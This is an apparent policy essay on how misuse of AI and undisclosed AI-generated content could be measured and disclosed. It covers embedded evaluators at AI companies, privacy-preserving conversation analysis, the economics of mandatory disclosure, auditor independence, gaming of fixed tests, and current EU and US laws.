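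Researchers in the United States have only partial protection. In 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover someone measuring how often a chatbot writes phishing emails.

Criminals could claim to be researchers, and one attacker in Anthropic's September 2026 report did pose as an honest finder of security flaws. This is a good argument against exempting everyone who merely says they are testing, but a much weaker one against protecting people who registered their study with a university beforehand. The company could still suspend the account while it checked.

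### Evaluators inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

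METR published its first results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement about what that evidence shows.

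The terms for outside evaluators have improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. In November, OpenAI announced a programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

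This work has not been about misuse rates. METR's two reports from inside Anthropic both concern automated AI research. The outside tests OpenAI commissioned for GPT-5, described in its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, covered abilities such as hacking and deception. Such tests show what a model could do for a criminal, but not how many criminals use it. To estimate that, evaluators would need a random sample of conversations or accounts, which is a different kind of access from time with a model and its developers.

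Either company could add this to an evaluator's scope. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions would hardly apply, because a misuse rate doesn't help a rival build a better model. Anthropic might still call the rate commercially sensitive, and if it removed the denominator, the evaluator should at least be free to say so. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that access is worth less without evaluator expertise and repeatable tests. An estimate that only six people can check is hard to repeat, so the evaluators would need to publish their rule, their sampling method and the number of conversations they reviewed.

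### Analysing conversations without reading them

AI companies can study conversations without having employees read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A model summarises a few attributes of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups so small that they could identify someone, and analysts see only the remaining groups and their sizes. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

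This design works well for common uses but poorly for rare ones. If only ten in a million conversations involve a serious attack, a system that hides groups smaller than 50 won't show them. A company can avoid the problem by giving the model one written rule and having it mark whether each conversation breaks it. Only the total would leave the system, and a total of ten wouldn't identify anyone.

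An outsider who receives that total still has to trust the company about the rule, the software and the sample. Publishing the rule solves part of this problem. For the software, the most promising tool is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the machine's owner can't read and that can prove which program it ran. An enclave normally protects a customer from a cloud provider, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains how two parties who distrust each other can share one by agreeing beforehand on the open-source code it will run. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in an evaluation of this type, using a private set of prompts meant to elicit harmful content. In principle, misuse could be counted the same way. The company would supply the conversations, the researchers would supply the program, and both would see only the result.

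The researchers could also measure the program's errors by adding a few hundred conversations that people had already labelled. If it caught 80% of the known misuse and wrongly marked 0.1% of the harmless conversations, they could correct the total with the Rogan–Gladen formula. For very rare misuse, the false-positive rate would have to be far lower than 0.1%, and confirming that would take many thousands of harmless examples.

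An enclave can't prove that the company put in a fair sample, because it has only the data it receives. The company could leave out its worst customers or a whole country. Researchers could check for this by holding 2,000 conversations of their own through ordinary accounts and giving the enclave a list of them that the company can't read. If the company said it had drawn one conversation in ten at random, about 200 should turn up in the sample, and chance would rarely put the number outside 174 to 226. If only 90 appeared, the sample would not be the one the company described. Some of the planted conversations would have to look like misuse, since a company might want to leave those out, and the people who wrote them would need protection from having their accounts closed.

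## Giving hosts a reason to look

Most ways of estimating the rate of undisclosed AI use depend on the host at some point, and the host can measure that rate more easily than anyone else. Whether it does depends largely on what it would gain or lose.

### The host's choice

Suppose that a platform would have to spend €2 million a year to measure undisclosed AI use, mainly on reviewers and on testing a detector. Publishing the rate would cost it another €10 million in lost business, because customers and advertisers would react to the figure while rivals published nothing. If the platform doesn't measure, it loses money only when an auditor checks and a regulator fines it. It therefore has a financial reason to measure and publish only if

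chance of audit × penalty > cost of measuring + business lost by publishing.

The right-hand side is €12 million, so with a 5% chance of an audit each year, the penalty has to exceed €12 million / 0.05, or €240 million. The table shows how that threshold moves when one term changes.

| Change (figures in € million) | Cost of measuring and publishing | Chance of audit | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
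| None | 12 | 5% | 240 |
| Hosts share the sampling work, so measuring costs 0.5 | 10.5 | 5% | 210 |
| Advertisers spend 5 more with hosts that publish | 7 | 5% | 140 |
| Rivals must publish too, so lost business falls to 4 | 6 | 5% | 120 |
| Auditors visit four times as often | 12 | 20% | 60 |
| Lawsuits over the published rate cost 4 | 16 | 5% | 320 |
| Shared sampling, rivals publish, more audits | 4.5 | 20% | 22.5 |

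Lost business makes up most of the cost, so cheaper measurement helps little, and a better detector alone would not persuade this platform to publish. Audits matter more, partly because the threat of a €240 million fine for a missing statistic is hard to believe. A small company would go bankrupt before paying the fine, and a regulator might never dare to impose it.

The platform can also measure and keep the result private. This costs €2 million and gives the platform information for improving its filters, but outsiders can't easily tell such a platform from one that never measured.

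### Why silence doesn't give a host away

One well-known argument implies that hosts would publish their AI shares even if no rule required it. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, trace it to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. Suppose five platforms have AI shares of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. Each platform knows its own share, but customers know only the five figures, not which platform has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume the average, 27%, for every platform, so the three with lower shares gain by publishing. Customers then infer that the remaining two average 50%, so the platform with 40% publishes as well, and everyone can work out that the last one has 60%. Economists call this unravelling.

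Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result. Three of them are that publishing costs nothing, that firms know their own quality, and that customers draw the right conclusion when a firm publishes nothing. At least the first two of these do not hold for hosts of AI material.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, explained why managers may hold back information even when releasing it would not harm the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information. Suppose there are five more platforms with the same AI shares that have never measured them. If the measured platforms with 40% and 60% stay silent, the silent group has seven members with an average share of 33.6%. Customers therefore assume 33.6% for each, which is lower than the true share of either platform that is withholding its figure. The 40% platform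 has no reason to publish, and the unravelling stops.

Observed behaviour fits Dye's account better than the unravelling argument. Restaurants seldom published their hygiene reports until the law made them, according to Dranove and Jin. In a laboratory game designed by Jin, Luca and Martin, players with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't, according to the abstract reproduced by Public Citizen. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other player to react.

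A register could remove the ambiguity. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, describe their earlier result that a voluntary database of test results restores unravelling, because a firm without results can prove that it has none. If an auditor certified which platforms had measured their AI share, the platform with 40% could no longer pass as unmeasured. But customers would still assume a 27% share for an unmeasured platform, so a platform that suspected its share was high would be better off never measuring it.

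### Why a duty to publish can stop the counting

Requiring hosts to publish whatever they find could give them less reason to look, since Matthews and Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Dranove and Jin illustrate this with a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose them all.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed formally that a firm values a test more highly if it may stay silent, because it can withhold a bad result. Suppose our platform thinks a low AI share, worth €6 million in extra business, is as likely as a high one that would cost it €10 million. If it is free to stay silent, measuring is worth 0.5 × 6 − 2, or €1 million, so it measures. If it must publish any result, measuring is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 − 2, or a loss of €4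 million, so it doesn't. (For simplicity, the calculation ignores how customers react to silence.) The public then doesn't learn the AI share even when it is low, a result the platform would have published voluntarily.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. They add that the drawback of a disclosure duty would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) is a partial counterpoint because, in its model, sellers who may stay silent spend too much on gathering information, which makes mandatory disclosure desirable. Overspending is less of a concern here because the public currently gets so few measurements.

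Tougher enforcement doesn't solve the problem if it targets only concealment. Dahm and colleagues model an agency that inspects firms and fines those it finds hiding a result. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting, but it also reduces testing. One reason is that the public trusts silent firms more when inspectors find nothing, so firms gain more by not testing. The largest possible fine may therefore not be the best one.

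Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that raising the damages for concealment, or the chance of being caught, can lead a seller to disclose less often. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) attributes this to investors becoming less cautious about silence when they expect compensation. The same paper describes a newer model by Schantl and Wagenhofer, in which higher damages don't reduce disclosure if silence harms the firm's reputation enough.

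In all these models, the penalty falls only on firms that know something. A rule for hosts therefore has to penalise the failure to measure. It should require hosts to measure on a fixed schedule, use a method they don't choose, and publish every result. It should also give someone outside the company the means to check.

### A required rate with a fixed method

Some product rules already require a test. American mattress makers, for example, must expose their products to a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes. Polinsky and Shavell, who cite this rule, note that it doesn't require makers to test for longer fires or toxic smoke. A regulator who sets a test method for AI text would face similar choices about minimum length, threshold and weighting, and could choose badly.

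Letting hosts choose the test would probably be worse. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers pick the test, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A platform might announce that it is "certified mostly human", which would tell readers very little. It could also commission several scans and publish only the lowest estimate of AI use. If three scans are each right on average but typically miss by about five percentage points, the lowest estimate will be about four points too low on average. Dranove and Jin describe the same bias in bond ratings, where issuers shop around for ratings.

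Even a fixed method can fail. European carmakers had to put each model through a standard laboratory fuel-consumption test at third-party facilities that they funded. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with fuel purchases by more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years. For 2014 models, the gap between rating and road use exceeded 50% on average, and about 65% of the rated improvement in fuel economy since the rules were introduced was false. Carmakers could remove side mirrors, tape over seams and over-inflate tyres, and the procedure did not expressly prohibit modifying the test car.

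The rating had been a consumer label for roughly a decade before there were carbon rules, and the gap for cars built before 2007 was small and fairly stable. The gap grew once fines and taxes depended on the rating. This suggests that hosts would cheat less on a published AI share if no penalty depended on how high it was, and regulators fined them only for failing to measure or for lying.

A platform could also game the measurement by running its clean-up in the week before sampling, or by steering AI posts into formats that the method leaves out. Random sampling dates would deal with the first. To catch the second, a regulator needs an equivalent of the Dutch fuel records, such as posts donated by users, to compare with the platform's own figure.

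### Auditors the host doesn't choose

The best evidence on auditing comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there hired and paid their own environmental auditors. An auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose certification, and no firm could audit a plant for more than three years running. Yet plants could buy a report for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit.

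The researchers randomly assigned half of 473 plants to a system in which a central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, the plants had to accept whichever auditor they drew, and a separate agency repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. False passes fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both the old and new systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

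The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Measuring AI use also involves more judgement than measuring smoke. Still, the old arrangement in Gujarat is close to what hosts use now. Meta picked the firm that audited its enforcement figures, and the EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms pay for their own yearly audits. American financial regulators tried a milder remedy after Enron collapsed. They barred accounting firms from selling consulting services to companies they audit, but the companies still hire and pay their auditors.

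A regulator could copy the Gujarat system by charging hosts a levy, assigning auditors at random and having a second team repeat a fifth of the work. American motor vehicle departments send anonymous customers to smog-check garages because a reputation for easy passes attracts business. The regulator could test its auditors in a similar way by including texts of known origin in the samples they receive.

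### Punishing false reports and protecting honest ones

A host required to publish its rate of undisclosed AI use may invent a low figure. To catch this, an auditor has to repeat the measurement, which is harder than noticing that the host published nothing. If an audit exposes a false figure only half the time, a 5% chance of audit becomes a 2.5% chance of punishment, and the penalty in the example has to double to €480 million to deter the host equally.

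Honest estimates also differ by chance, so the penalty should depend on how the host measured. Suppose a platform reports an AI share of 10% from 2,000 random posts and the auditor finds 14% in another 2,000. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about two points, so the platform would have to show its records. If it followed the method, it should pay no penalty.

Another approach is to reduce the legal risk for hosts that find and report problems. A company that counts AI use creates evidence that others can demand, as the music labels did from DistroKid. In the table, such lawsuits raise the necessary penalty from €240 million to €320 million. A law could stop litigants from using a properly measured rate as proof that the host knew about particular breaches.

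A host could abuse this protection by reporting the same problem every year and doing nothing about it. To prevent this, the law could keep hosts liable for specific cases they knew about and ignored, and withdraw the protection from hosts that make no attempt to deal with the problems they report.

### Pressure from customers, advertisers and rivals

Customers exert little pressure because each has little at stake. Dranove and Jin note that most patients don't know that hospital report cards exist. A gamed measure may not even harm customers. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers were fooled by the cheating but gained on balance, because cheating made the rules cheaper to meet and so kept prices down.

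Advertisers are fewer and spend more. If they spend €200 million a year with the platform in the example, a credible threat to cut that by more than 6% unless the platform publishes a rate would outweigh the €12 million cost. They could write the method and the right to an audit into their contracts, but they would probably ask about bots before undisclosed AI text.

An industry body could sample all its members by the same method and publish their rates on the same day, so that no member would stand out for having measured. Industries have long done similar things. The Chicago Board of Trade began grading wheat in 1848, and in 1894 American fire insurers set up a bureau that tested electrical devices for a fee.

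These schemes helped sellers of good products stand out, but they work less well when the news is bad for the whole industry. Dranove and Jin point out that all cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful. Social media companies might be similarly reluctant to disclose AI text, so shared sampling is more useful as a cheap way to meet a legal duty than as a substitute for one.

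### What current laws require

None of the main AI and platform laws in force or about to take effect in the EU and the United States requires a host to publish the prevalence of undisclosed AI use or misuse.

| Law | What it requires | Closest it comes to a rate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Telling people when they deal with AI, marking AI output, labelling deepfakes and some texts | Marks that could make counting easier |
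| EU Digital Services Act | Reports on content moderation, yearly audits of very large platforms | Error rates of moderation software |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None, though auditors could ask for one |
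| US securities law | Disclosure of risks that matter to investors | A share of revenue, if the company thinks it matters |

AI labels became compulsory in the EU on August 2, 2026, when the AI Act's transparency duties began to apply (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026). According to Kovalchuk's *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (2026), providers of AI systems must tell people that they are dealing with one and, where required, put a machine-readable mark on its output. The paper also explains that organisations using the systems must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Further duties to mark text, images, audio and video took effect on December 2 (iMagazine, *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami*, 2026).

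If the marks survive copying, a platform could count marked posts almost for free. The count would be a minimum, because editing can destroy a mark and some models won't add one. Counting marks would also reduce only the €2 million in the example, not the larger cost of publishing.

The Act's separate code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to measuring misuse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the EU's AI Office told companies in July how analysing a model's use can be part of monitoring it after release. That could include randomly sampling conversations, but Uuk describes the guidance as concerning companies' own risk assessments and mentions no published rate of misuse.

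The American state laws deal with severe risks from the most advanced models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents from January 1, 2027. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than the cost of measuring in the example. California's law has applied since January 2026. Illinois's is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of those audits will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors.

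The US Federal Trade Commission is using its older powers against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency demanded documents from both companies, reportedly including some on safety incidents and safeguards. Such an inquiry can establish whether a company has measured misuse without disclosing it, which outsiders normally can't do. One drawback is that a company could be charged with deception for publishing a wrong figure, whereas publishing nothing leaves no statement to challenge.

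Europe already has penalties of roughly the right size. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover. With a 5% chance of audit, the expected fine at that level would exceed the €12 million cost for any host with a turnover above €4 billion. But hosts have no duty to measure undisclosed AI use, so the Commission can't use the fine to make them do it.

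### What companies tell investors

Securities filings are a useful test of a general duty to disclose, because American law makes companies responsible for omissions as well as errors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), published in November, compares AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. It uses a language model to sort 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

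In half of the 1,901 cases, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. Disclosure depended heavily on who was harmed. Filings covered the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as a chatbot's false answers or a car's faulty software, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

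These companies mostly disclosed what could cost them money. For example, their filings missed 42% of fraud and scam incidents, which involve the company's system but leave victims with most of the loss. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Even when a filing already covered the risk, the next one usually left the passage unchanged or revised it in general terms.

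Coverage has improved. In 2022 the filings missed 68% of incidents, but in the first six months of 2026 they missed only 26%. Part of the improvement may be boilerplate. Allmendinger and colleagues cite cybersecurity research finding that regulators' 2011 guidance led companies to warn of attacks regardless of their exposure, which made the warnings less useful for predicting later breaches.

The study probably overstates how much filings cover, because it counts a general warning about a type of risk as disclosure. It also leaves out companies that had not been filing with the American regulator, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The databases have the same gaps as news coverage.

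Anthropic's estimate of the revenue from rule-breaking customers fits the pattern, since stricter enforcement could slow its growth. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that public authorities could get companies to include other harms in their filings by making those harms expensive, for instance through fines. That would probably produce more warnings, but a warning that misuse may occur doesn't show how often it does, so disclosure rules meant for investors can't replace a duty to measure misuse.

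Publication can still change behaviour when it covers counts of what happened. The study cites evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

### Objections

The burden would fall hardest on small hosts. A forum with 50,000 posts needs nearly as large a sample as LinkedIn for the same precision, and reading 1,000 posts at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. Economic theory supports the complaint. Jovanovic showed in 1982 that when firms stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, forcing them to disclose wastes money.

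Exempting small hosts would leave them unmeasured, and spammers might move to them. A regulator could instead pick 50 small hosts at random each year, sample 100 posts from each, and publish one rate of undisclosed AI use for the group. Those 5,000 posts would show whether small hosts had a problem without burdening any of them much.

Privacy is a serious objection to auditing chatbot conversations, but a weak one for public posts, songs and books. An AI company would need to release only a total and the sample size. Auditors would still have to see some conversations to check the labels, so they should work on the company's premises or inside an enclave. For very rare misuse, publishing an upper limit may be the better choice.

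Hosts may also fear that measurement will lead to false accusations. They can estimate the share of undisclosed AI use without accusing anyone, but a manager might later ask for the list of flagged accounts. The rule could prohibit hosts from punishing people based on the sample, except for serious crimes such as child abuse, and could require them to report the detector's false-positive rate beside the result.

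The hardest objection to answer is that hosts will learn to game any fixed method, as carmakers did. The regulator can change part of the method each year and run the old and new versions on the same sample, which would show how much of any change in the official figure came from the method. It can also keep comparing that figure with evidence from users. Some gaming would remain, but the car ratings kept some value even after years of it, since about a third of the improvement they showed was real.
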